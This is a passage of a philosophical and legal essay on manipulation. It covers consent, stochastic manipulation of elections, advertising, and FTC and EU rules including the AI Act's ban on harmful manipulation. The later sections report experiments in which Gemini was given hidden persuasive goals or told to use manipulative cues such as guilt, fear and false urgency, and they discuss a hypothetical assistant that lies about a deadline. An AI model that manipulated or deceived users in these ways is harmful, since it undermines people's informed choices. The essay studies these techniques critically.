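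Mandava and Millum then apply this to manipulation, which they define as any non-coercive way of motivating people that disrespects their autonomy. In one of their examples, a member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passer-by a flower and asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the movement, but feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays. They say he has manipulated her, but they consider her consent valid because she knew what she was paying for and could have walked on.

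They reach a different verdict about Bill, who sells Anne a broken bicycle after telling her it is in perfect shape. Her consent is invalid because he lied about something relevant to her decision. Even if she could have discovered the faults by riding the bicycle around the block, Bill would have no right to her money. So an agreement can be invalid even when the target could easily have avoided the influence that produced it.

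The reason seems to be that consent places a requirement on the person who asks for it. Writing about consent to sex, Bromwich and Millum distinguish the requirement to disclose relevant facts from the requirement that the other person understand them. They argue that deception invalidates consent by violating the disclosure requirement. Bill fails to disclose the bicycle's condition even if Anne could easily have found it out herself.

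Mandava and Millum conclude that deceptive manipulation is the only kind that invalidates consent. This goes too far if some people cannot resist a manipulation that involves no lie. For example, a passer-by with a compulsion to repay gifts might give a man her rent money as soon as he hands her a flower. A threat that leaves someone no reasonable alternative usually also relieves her of responsibility. The passer-by has the same alternatives as anyone else on the street, but we might well not hold her responsible for paying. If the man knew about her compulsion, it seems wrong for him to keep the money. So an agreement can be invalid because the influence behind it was hard to resist, though there can be other reasons.

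Their view also has an uncomfortable result for Alan, the campaigner whom a medical researcher surprised on live television. Mandava and Millum discuss a man called Sebastian, who will give to charity if someone asks him in front of his colleagues. They say it is not manipulative to ask him when he happens to be in the break room, but it is manipulative to lure him there with a false promise of cake. If the researcher tricked Alan into the studio in a similar way, their view implies that the researcher wronged Alan but that Alan's consent to join the trial is still valid. Many people will find that easier to accept about a small donation than about medical research. Mandava and Millum allow such recruitment only if the outcome is good enough and there is no ethically preferable way to get consent for the research.

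### Who answers for the choice

A person who gives in to an influence she could easily have resisted usually remains responsible for what she does. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of a man who has promised himself not to snack for six months. He has a few urges to snack each day. He can always resist them, but he sometimes gives in. A manipulator then induces one more such urge a day. It would be odd to say that the man is responsible for giving in to his own urges but not to the added ones, which are no harder to resist.

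This does not make the manipulator any less responsible. Even if the man should have left the biscuits alone, he can reasonably resent someone for tampering with his desires, just as the owner of an unlocked bicycle can resent the thief.

How easily an influence can be resisted matters more when a third person bears the loss. Suppose the ordinary passer-by pays for her flower with money her flatmate gave her for the electricity bill. The flatmate can blame her, since being given a flower is a poor excuse, whereas a cashier who hands over the contents of the till at gunpoint has a good one. People who could have resisted an influence if they had noticed it fall between these two cases, and how much we blame them depends on whether they should have noticed.

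### A close vote

An influence that almost everyone resists can still change the outcome of a large group's decision. Suppose a town with 100,000 voters holds a referendum on selling its hospital. Left alone, 49,600 would vote for the sale and 50,400 against. A company that wants to buy the hospital sends every opponent a misleading message tailored to her worries. Each message has a 2 percent chance of changing its reader's vote.

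1. Any given opponent has a 98 percent chance of voting as she would have voted anyway.
2. Two percent of 50,400 is 1,008, so the company can expect about 1,000 people to switch, or one percent of the electorate.
3. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 401 switches are enough to win.
4. If people respond independently of each other, the number who switch will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The expected result is a win for the sale by 50,608 votes to 49,392.

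The company cannot predict which voters will switch, but it can be almost sure that enough of them will. The standard deviation of the number of switches is about 31, so a total below 401 would be more than nineteen standard deviations below the expected number. Real campaigns are less predictable because people do not respond independently. For instance, if a newspaper exposed the messages, thousands of readers might reject them at once.

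Benn and Lazar call this kind of influence stochastic manipulation. It is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour, but it has a significant effect on the group. They argue that it does not gravely wrong the individuals, because the chance of moving each of them was low and a single vote almost certainly makes no difference to what happens to the voter. Their concern is that a few people gain so much power over so many.

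Avoidability therefore offers the town little protection. Even if every voter could easily have ignored the message, more than 600 of the people who switched would have had to ignore it to stop the sale, and none of them had much reason to think that her own vote would matter. Benn and Lazar say that stochastic manipulation exploits this failure to coordinate. In their shopping example, buying a product with an Amazon Prime badge may benefit each customer, but all the purchases together drive Amazon's competitors out of business.

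They add that such influence can do harm even when it doesn't work. People tend to think that it works on others but not on themselves. If they believe that someone else controls their opponents' votes, they have little reason to debate those opponents in good faith. This harm depends on how strong people think the influence is rather than on how strong it is.

Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, also use the term "stochastic manipulation", but for campaigns that target no specific individual. Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, promoted an existing protest movement called "Do So!" with graffiti that seemed to come from young people. According to its chief executive, Alexander Nix, the aim was to make the young too apathetic to vote. He expected young Afro-Caribbeans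 to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbeans, whose community tended to support his client, to vote because their parents told them to. Nix boasted that this swung the election by about 6 percent, but he was giving a sales presentation, and Pham and colleagues note that he is known for exaggerating.

They argue that the campaign threatened the election's legitimacy even if it undermined no individual's autonomy. Each young person who abstained might have been able to endorse her choice on reflection, but young voters as a group could not have endorsed theirs. We may not need to appeal to the group, though, because the firm disguised its graffiti as the work of ordinary young people and so deceived everyone who believed that, including those who went on to vote.

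Some philosophers think a group can suffer a harm that none of its members suffers. Pruss (2013) imagines a racist who moves people with round ears to different points on a target where every point is equally likely to be hit. No round-eared person's own risk goes up, but Pruss argues that the risk to the group does. He also points out that the racist must then have benefited many other groups of the same size. Harm to some group is therefore easy to find, and we need a reason to care about a particular one. The reason is fairly clear for an electorate, because its members have to decide together and live with the result.

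### Small wrongs and honest campaigns

Someone might object that stochastic manipulation is still made up of individual wrongs. The company tried to mislead 50,400 people, and if each attempt was slightly wrong, we might not need a special theory about groups to explain how the whole campaign could be very wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether small wrongs add up in this way. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes the common objection that utilitarianism sums benefits and burdens across people as if they all belonged to one person. Anyone who accepts that objection may deny that thousands of slight complaints amount to a grave one.

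But we can judge how badly someone has acted without adding up complaints. A thief who takes a penny from each of a million bank accounts gives no account holder much to complain about, yet he has stolen £10,000. Similarly, the company may have acted very badly even though it didn't seriously wrong any voter. This seems right, but it leaves out the residents who never received a message. They lose their hospital too, and their complaint is about the company's power over the result, which is what concerns Benn and Lazar.

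A harder problem is that honest campaigns also influence groups. Suppose the hospital's doctors had sent supporters of the sale an accurate leaflet about waiting times, and 2 percent had changed their minds. The leaflet would have been just as unlikely to change any particular reader's mind, and it could have decided the vote in a slightly different town. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) observes that neither trying to change people's behaviour nor succeeding can settle whether an act is ethical.

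Pham and colleagues can distinguish the two campaigns because they adapt Klenk's idea of careless influence to groups. On their definition, someone who aims to get a group to do something manipulates it only if he disregards whether his method reveals reasons to do it. The doctors presumably chose the leaflet because it revealed such reasons. Benn and Lazar's concern about power extends beyond manipulation. If one billionaire could reach every voter with accurate leaflets and nobody else could afford to answer him, he would have a disturbing amount of power without manipulating anyone.

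### If advertising is weak

Philosophers were arguing about the power of advertising long before anyone could target it automatically. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots.

*Advertising and behavior control* (Arrington 1982) examines whether techniques such as exaggerated praise and subliminal messages deprive consumers of desires of their own, rational desires, free choice or control. It concludes that advertising does not "intrinsically or frequently" violate consumers' autonomy in any of these senses. Crisp's reply, *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, argues that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and causes desires in a way that removes the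 possibility of decision. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 to show that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

If Phillips is right, Crisp's argument probably fails for most advertisements, and Arrington's claim that advertising does not frequently violate autonomy would look stronger. But a small effect on sales does not prove that people could decide freely, and Phillips's evidence could not rule out manipulation. An advertisement that plays on loneliness to sell an expensive watch may be manipulative even if only one viewer in a thousand buys the watch.

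On Benn and Lazar's account, a weak influence would wrong each consumer less seriously. They think online advertising has little effect on most individuals, and that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. They still worry about its effect on groups, because if ten million people see the watch advertisement and one in a thousand buys the watch, the company gains 10,000 customers.

If Galbraith's complaint is about advertising as a whole, evidence that single advertisements are weak would not settle it either. Someone who sees 5,000 different advertisements, each with a one in a thousand chance of selling her something, can expect to make five purchases because of them. Benn and Lazar warn against treating repeated views of the same advertisement like rolls of a die, since a person who has ignored it ten times will probably ignore it again. But the fact that someone has ignored an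 advertisement for shirts is weaker evidence that she will ignore one for shoes.

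## Avoidability and effect thresholds in law

American and European law set different limits on how businesses may influence their customers. In the United States, a practice counts as unfair only if it causes an injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. In the European Union, the main test is whether a practice is likely to distort a typical consumer's decisions.

### Injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid

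The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes, allows it to call a practice unfair only if three things are true:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
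3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Congress passed this provision in 1994, but the tests come from a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. The FTC wrote that it normally relies on consumers to compare the available options and reject bad ones, and that it steps in when a seller unreasonably creates or exploits an obstacle to their doing this.

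In one of the FTC's examples, a company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. In others, sellers withheld information about price or performance, or promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. A philosopher might classify these as coercion, concealment and the exploitation of a weakness, but the FTC groups them together because each stops customers from protecting themselves.

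The word "reasonably" matters because consumers can almost always avoid an injury somehow. The FTC concedes in a footnote that they could hire independent experts to test every product before buying it, but this would usually cost too much to be practical. The test is also about avoiding the injury rather than the influence. A customer who cannot resist a sales pitch may still avoid losing money if she can easily return what she bought.

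A federal court applied the test to an interface in *FTC v. Amazon* (2016). Children playing games from Amazon's app store could buy virtual items with real money, often without anyone entering a password, and Amazon charged their parents. A parent who knew about this could have blocked the purchases in the device's settings or asked for a refund afterwards. The court still held Amazon liable. It considered it unreasonable to expect parents to know that a "free" app could lead to charges, and it counted the time they spent seeking refunds as a further injury. So an injury that takes very little effort to prevent can still count as not reasonably avoidable, because people may have no reason to make that effort.

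### Material distortion in EU consumer law

Under the general test in the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

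This definition combines an impaired ability with a changed decision. The first part resembles Saghai's revised account of easy resistance, which depends on whether an influence weakens the target's capacities or makes them harder to use. The second concerns strength of effect. A practice could change a decision without impairing any ability. If a shop truthfully tells a customer that a cheaper kettle is just as good, she may change her decision, but she is better informed than before.

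The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) summarize how courts and authorities apply the directive. They have to prove only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that anyone actually decided differently. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The test is not statistical, so it does not require that a particular percentage of customers was affected. The EU's highest court added in 2024 that an average consumer may still have cognitive biases.

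The directive also bans aggressive practices, which significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to pressure her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. A lender who threatens to call in a struggling customer's debt unless she buys insurance might meet this definition, but a shop with no power over its customers would not.

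An annex to the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority that finds one of these does not have to show that the practice distorted anyone's behaviour.

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, borrows the directive's language about material distortion and adds a requirement of harm. It prohibits selling or using an AI system if all of the following elements are present. The European Commission explains each element in guidelines that do not bind courts.

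1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Act defines none of these terms. The Commission gives the example of images that flash by too quickly for people to notice them. It understands purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. No human has to intend any of this, since a system may learn such techniques in training.
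2. **Objective or effect.** The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. Either is enough, but the Commission says that the impact must be substantial and not merely minor.
3. **Appreciable impairment of an informed decision.** The technique substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities normally consider an average member of the group that the system affects. If the manipulation is highly personalized, they may consider a particular individual instead.
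4. **Significant harm.** The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

The guidelines also cite a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, according to which the ban covers influences that people are aware of but may be unable to control or resist. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly sorted open influences by whether the target can resist them. The ban probably does not apply if a companion chatbot clumsily tries to guilt-trip a user who recognizes the tactic and could easily log off.

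In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized an earlier draft of the Act for leaving key terms undefined and for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They pointed out that a system could change what people like now and affect their behaviour only much later. The final text still refers only to behaviour. The Commission reduces the gap by counting interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, and by including harm that occurs at any time, as long as it is reasonably likely.

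### A false countdown timer under the three tests

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant recommends a kettle for 30 euros, or 30 dollars in America, and shows a clock counting down the last ten minutes of a discount that actually has no deadline. A million customers see the clock, and one in a hundred, or 10,000 people, buy a kettle they would not otherwise have bought.

It is doubtful whether the injury is substantial under the American test, since each buyer spent 30 dollars and received a kettle. But the FTC says that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it could add up the losses. They come to at most 300,000 dollars, minus whatever the kettles are worth to their buyers.

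Whether customers could reasonably have avoided the injury depends on what they knew. A customer who had seen the clock restart could easily have avoided the injury, but one who believed the deadline was real had no reason to test the clock, much as Amazon's customers had no reason to look for a setting. A false deadline seems to benefit only the shop.

The FTC would probably call the timer deceptive instead of unfair. Fair explains in an outline of the law that an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their decision, and that the FTC need not prove actual injury. The "not reasonably avoidable" test would then not apply.

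The annex to the European directive lists as unfair any false claim that an offer will last only a very limited time, made to rush people into a decision. A shop's false countdown timer is therefore unfair even if almost everyone ignores it. If the annex did not list this practice, an authority would have to decide whether the timer was likely to change the average consumer's decision. Evidence that 99 out of 100 customers were unmoved would not settle the matter, because the test is not statistical.

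Under the AI Act, the timer seems to be a deceptive technique, and the shop uses it to hurry people. It is less clear that false information about one deadline substantially reduces a customer's ability to make an informed decision. But the case would almost certainly fail for lack of significant harm. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. On that reading, even ten million sales of unwanted kettles might not count as significant harm.

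If the assistant used the same clock to sell a ruinous loan, the harm could be significant and the ban might well apply, even though the clock would be no harder to ignore.

Suppose the company in the hospital referendum had used an AI system to send its misleading messages. The two consumer laws would be of little use, since voting is not a purchase. Article 5(1)(a) is not limited to commerce, and it covers harm to groups and to people the system never contacted. But since each message had only a small chance of changing a vote, the company could argue that it did not materially distort the average voter's behaviour. The Act mentions distorting the behaviour of a group, which might answer that argument, but the Commission's focus on an average individual makes this uncertain.

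### Conditions of liability

These rules use avoidability and effect to decide when a business is liable, not to define manipulation. The Commission explicitly says that AI systems can be manipulative and still fall outside Article 5's prohibition if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking.

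Neither legal system treats an influence as manipulative just because it is hard to avoid. Both laws require some objectionable conduct as well as a result. The customers with dismantled furnaces had no easy way out, but the company coerced them rather than manipulated them. A smoker who quits because a doctor's accurate warning frightened her may be unable to stop thinking about it, but the doctor has not created or exploited an obstacle to her decision.

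This separation is less clear in the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026 to replace the 2005 directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters regard manipulation as one way of materially distorting behaviour. If courts read it that way, the general ban would not cover a manipulative interface that was unlikely to distort anyone's decisions.

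### Whether the law needs a threshold

One reason for a threshold is that an authority can often show that people lost money, but can rarely find out what a designer intended or whether a particular customer could have resisted. The FTC once also considered whether conduct was immoral or unscrupulous, but stopped treating this as a separate test because such conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. The argument from ease of proof supports requiring injury better than it supports requiring that the injury be unavoidable, since unavoidability can itself be hard to prove.

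The Commission also infers from the size of the fines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A penalty on that scale would be far out of proportion for a single shop that used a countdown timer to sell a kettle.

Thresholds also restrain the agencies that enforce the law. J. Howard Beales, who then directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, warned in *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority* (2003) that the concept of unfairness can be misused without a principled basis for applying it. The agency had overused the concept for a period, then almost entirely avoided it in the 1990s. In Europe, national authorities apply Article 5, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the system as highly fragmented, so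 a vague ban without a threshold could mean very different things in different countries.

A threshold can leave weak but common practices unregulated. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports the Commission's estimates that more than 80 percent of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative marketing, and that such practices cost consumers 10.3 billion euros a year. Spread over roughly 450 million people, that is about 23 euros each. The Commission wants the new law, so its figures deserve some caution. But if they are roughly right, a rule that requires significant harm to each individual would miss most of the loss.

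None of the reasons for a threshold requires measuring harm one person at a time. The FTC can add small injuries together, and an authority can act proportionately by ordering a shop to remove its timer without imposing a large fine. The AI Act's high threshold is easier to defend where consumer law still applies below it than where no other law does, as may be the case for political messages.

Whether consumers should have to protect themselves from avoidable harm also depends on the purpose of consumer law. Herrine writes that American agencies spent four decades promoting informed choice, then began to justify their actions by other values too, such as protecting the vulnerable and preventing harassment. Leaving people to avoid the harms they easily can makes sense if the aim is informed choice, but the fact that a customer could have hung up the phone matters less when the aim is to stop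 harassment.

### A right against manipulation, and bans by list

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated, which he understands as being tricked in a way that fails to respect one's capacity for reflective choice. Such a right would not depend on how much the target lost or how easily she could have escaped. It could also cover failed attempts. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024) points out that Sunstein's earlier account covered manipulative practices in general, not only successful ones.

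A general legal right against manipulation would be hard to apply. Sunstein acknowledged in an earlier essay, *Manipulation as Theft*, that a law against manipulation as such risks being vague and covering too much. The law also does not forbid every lie or unkindness. He suggested starting with bans on particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent.

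The proposed Digital Fairness Act takes this approach. It would keep the directive's existing list and add a new list of deceptive interfaces that are unfair in every circumstance. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is running out, wording that shames people for refusing, and pre-ticked boxes. The railway company's insurance box would therefore be illegal even though customers can untick it with one click. A button that makes people say they do not want to protect their data, like the one in Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild design, would apparently be illegal too.

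A list of banned practices saves authorities from having to prove an effect in each case, but designers can invent tricks that are not on it. In the FTC Act of 1914, Congress chose the general word "unfair" partly because it thought defining every unfair practice would be an endless task. The European proposal would instead let the Commission add deceptive designs to the blacklist without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

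The proposal also uses avoidability as a remedy. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that traders would have to let adults switch off certain features that keep them engaged, including automatic play and features that simulate personal relationships. This option would help a user who has noticed that a chatbot's affection keeps her online and wants it to stop, but it would do less for someone who has not noticed or is too attached to the chatbot to use the switch.

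In early December 2026, the proposal still had to pass through the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Its wording may change, and as drafted it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

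## Assessing AI systems that shape beliefs and choices

A chatbot can flatter, frighten or mislead its users, and it can also convince them with facts. To assess whether it manipulates them, researchers could count the tricks it uses, measure how often users do what it recommends, or find out how easily users could have refused. They now have a good deal of evidence on the first two, but very little on the third.

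### What definitions written for AI say about resistance

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define coercion as influence through "irresistible incentives" and persuasion as influence that "can (theoretically) be resisted". They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, alongside rational persuasion. On this scheme, every manipulative influence can be resisted in theory, though it may be very hard to resist in practice. This is nearly the opposite of the "only if" version of the avoidability criterion.

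Under their definition, a system's output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition requires a likely effect but doesn't mention resistance. Taken literally, it implies that a false deadline that would convince almost nobody is not manipulative. They may not have intended this, because their definition of rationally persuasive output uses the same phrase about being likely to influence people.

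*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses an earlier, broader definition, which Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 for AI systems that communicate in language. They called such a system's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because it has bypassed her reasoning, put her in a faulty mental state or pressured her. Pressure means any penalty from the system, however small, for not doing what it says. A companion chatbot that threatens to sulk if its user logs off could therefore count as manipulative, even if she hardly minds. Kenton and colleagues chose a wide definition for safety and admitted that it might be too wide. Klenk objects that it would burden designers with too many requirements and obscure what manipulation is.

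Klenk's alternative is the account of careless influence, which he now calls the "indifference criterion". Suppose a digital health assistant tells a user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On this account, whether the assistant manipulates her depends on whether the aim of showing her reasons explains why it uses that message. It makes no difference whether she can easily dismiss the message.

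He also objects on practical grounds to defining manipulation as hidden influence. If an influence stops being manipulative once people notice it, a company can put the burden on its users by telling them to be more observant. The avoidability criterion has the same problem. A company whose chatbot guilt-trips users could teach them to ignore guilt trips, then claim the chatbot no longer manipulates anyone.

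*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) gives resistance a more direct role. It lists reasons why influence may be unethical, under the headings of secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (roughly, serving someone else's interests). Under agency, it says that influence may be unethical "to the extent that it is difficult to resist", and gives flattery and seduction as techniques that can make influence difficult to resist. On this view, influence may be more unethical the harder it is to resist, but the paper does not say that this makes it manipulative, and it declines to settle what manipulation is.

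A designer who used the list as a set of tests would wrongly flag a tutoring program that teaches Euclid's proof, because its influence is very hard to resist. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say only that irresistible influence "may" be unethical, so this example does not refute them. But their list does not specify when such influence is unethical.

### Google DeepMind's test of harmful manipulation

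In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They think the process itself always harms people, even when nothing bad results. Their definition therefore sets no minimum effect, and an attempt can be manipulative even if it fails.

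In the experiments' public policy task, participants considered a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess and a slower one with few side effects.

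Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. In one version the researchers gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative techniques.

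Participants then gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant started on the opposite side from the cards or the model and ended on their side. They counted it as strengthened if the participant started on that side, or neutral, and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme. The figures below, calculated from the study's counts, show how many participants flipped, out of those who started on the opposite side.

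| Subject | Read cards | Talked to a model with a hidden goal | Talked to a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model did significantly better than the cards, with no significant difference between the two. In health, only the model told to manipulate did better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it less engaging in conversations about health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users.

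To measure behaviour, the researchers offered participants a chance to act on their final opinion, sometimes at a cost. Participants in the policy task could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group the researchers had invented. About 34 percent of those who had read cards signed a petition that matched the cards' position, compared with 39 percent for the model with a hidden goal and 40 percent for the model told to manipulate. The rise in donations, from 12 percent to about 15 percent, was not significant. In the finance task, the share who staked an extra bonus on their chosen investments rose from 52 percent to 60 and 62 percent with the two models. The model had no significant effect on behaviour in the health task.

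The researchers also counted manipulative techniques, but only in the policy conversations. A second language model read Gemini's replies and looked for eight "cues":

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making the user doubt the people and institutions around her
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they only gave it a goal.

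These counts are uncertain. The second model matched experts' labels about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labellers only 57 percent of the time on a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Klenk gives a reason to expect this difficulty. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone.

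Using more manipulative techniques did not consistently produce larger effects. In the policy task, more than three times as many replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, but almost the same share of opponents switched sides. Within individual conversations, participants were less likely to move in Gemini's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned an out-group or raised doubts about their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure techniques and effects separately.

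That advice seems right, but the study doesn't show that the techniques are ineffective. Appeals to fear may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting, and a correlation can't distinguish the two. In the health task, telling Gemini to manipulate raised the share who flipped from 41 to 55 percent, though nobody counted the cues in that task.

The effects also do not measure how much Gemini manipulated people. The researchers call them "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to good reasons as well as to tricks. Talking to a chatbot differs from reading a card in many harmless ways; for example, participants could ask the chatbot what a fund invests in. The experiments also did not test whether the participants who changed their minds could easily have resisted.

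### How persuasive AI systems are, and why

Other researchers have studied persuasive power without asking whether it was manipulative. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

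The human persuaders had strong incentives to succeed. For most groups, the best persuader could win £1,000. The laypeople with the best results came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the policy positions themselves, and were paid to research them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
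|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to persuade by providing information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

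Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it somewhat less well, and participants were poor at spotting errors, so the AI may not have won by informing people. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

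So it is unclear how much of the effect came from accurate information. A false claim may be an honest mistake rather than a trick, but someone persuaded by it has not responded to a good reason. The experiments also do not establish why more claims persuade more people. A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, which would be a respectable way to convince her. She may also take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without considering the claims.

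In September 2026, the researchers surveyed participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, which had been 7.3 points.

### Two assistants

Suppose an electricity company has 10,000 customers who would keep their current tariff if left alone. Assistant A accurately tells them what they would have paid last year on a fixed tariff and what it would cost to leave it early, and 3,000 of them switch. Assistant B falsely tells the same customers that the fixed tariff closes at midnight, and 200 of them switch.

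| Test | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only | Far more worrying | Hardly worrying |
| Technique only | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Avoidability | Customers can easily refuse to switch, but may be unable to doubt the figures | Hard to avoid for customers who trust the deadline, easy for those who know it is false |

A test that measures only the size of an assistant's effect would wrongly rate the assistant that gave customers good advice as more manipulative than the one that lied to them. If the company set a limit of 10 percent, it would withdraw the first and keep the second. The same test would have rated Hackenburg and colleagues' AI as more manipulative when it wrote long, informative replies than when they forced it to be brief.

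The figures of 30 and 2 percent are not enough to judge either assistant by the avoidability test, because average effects do not show how many people could have refused. Applying the test requires knowing what would have happened to a customer with a reason to say no. For example, a customer who is moving house next month can hear all of assistant A's figures, agree with them and decline in a few seconds. But if the test covers beliefs as well as choices, assistant A fails it, because she cannot help believing that the fixed tariff was cheaper last year.

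Under the avoidability test, whether assistant B is manipulative depends on the customer, as it did with the false countdown timer. Assistant B would not count as manipulating a customer who knew that the deadline was false, even if she hurried anyway.

The technique test correctly identifies which assistant manipulates people, but it can miss misleading omissions. If assistant A mentioned the saving but left out the exit fee, everything it said would still be true, and a search for guilt, fear and false urgency would find nothing. Yet it would mislead customers by omission, as Gorin's medical researcher does his dying patients. A good technique test would have to check for important omissions as well as objectionable words.

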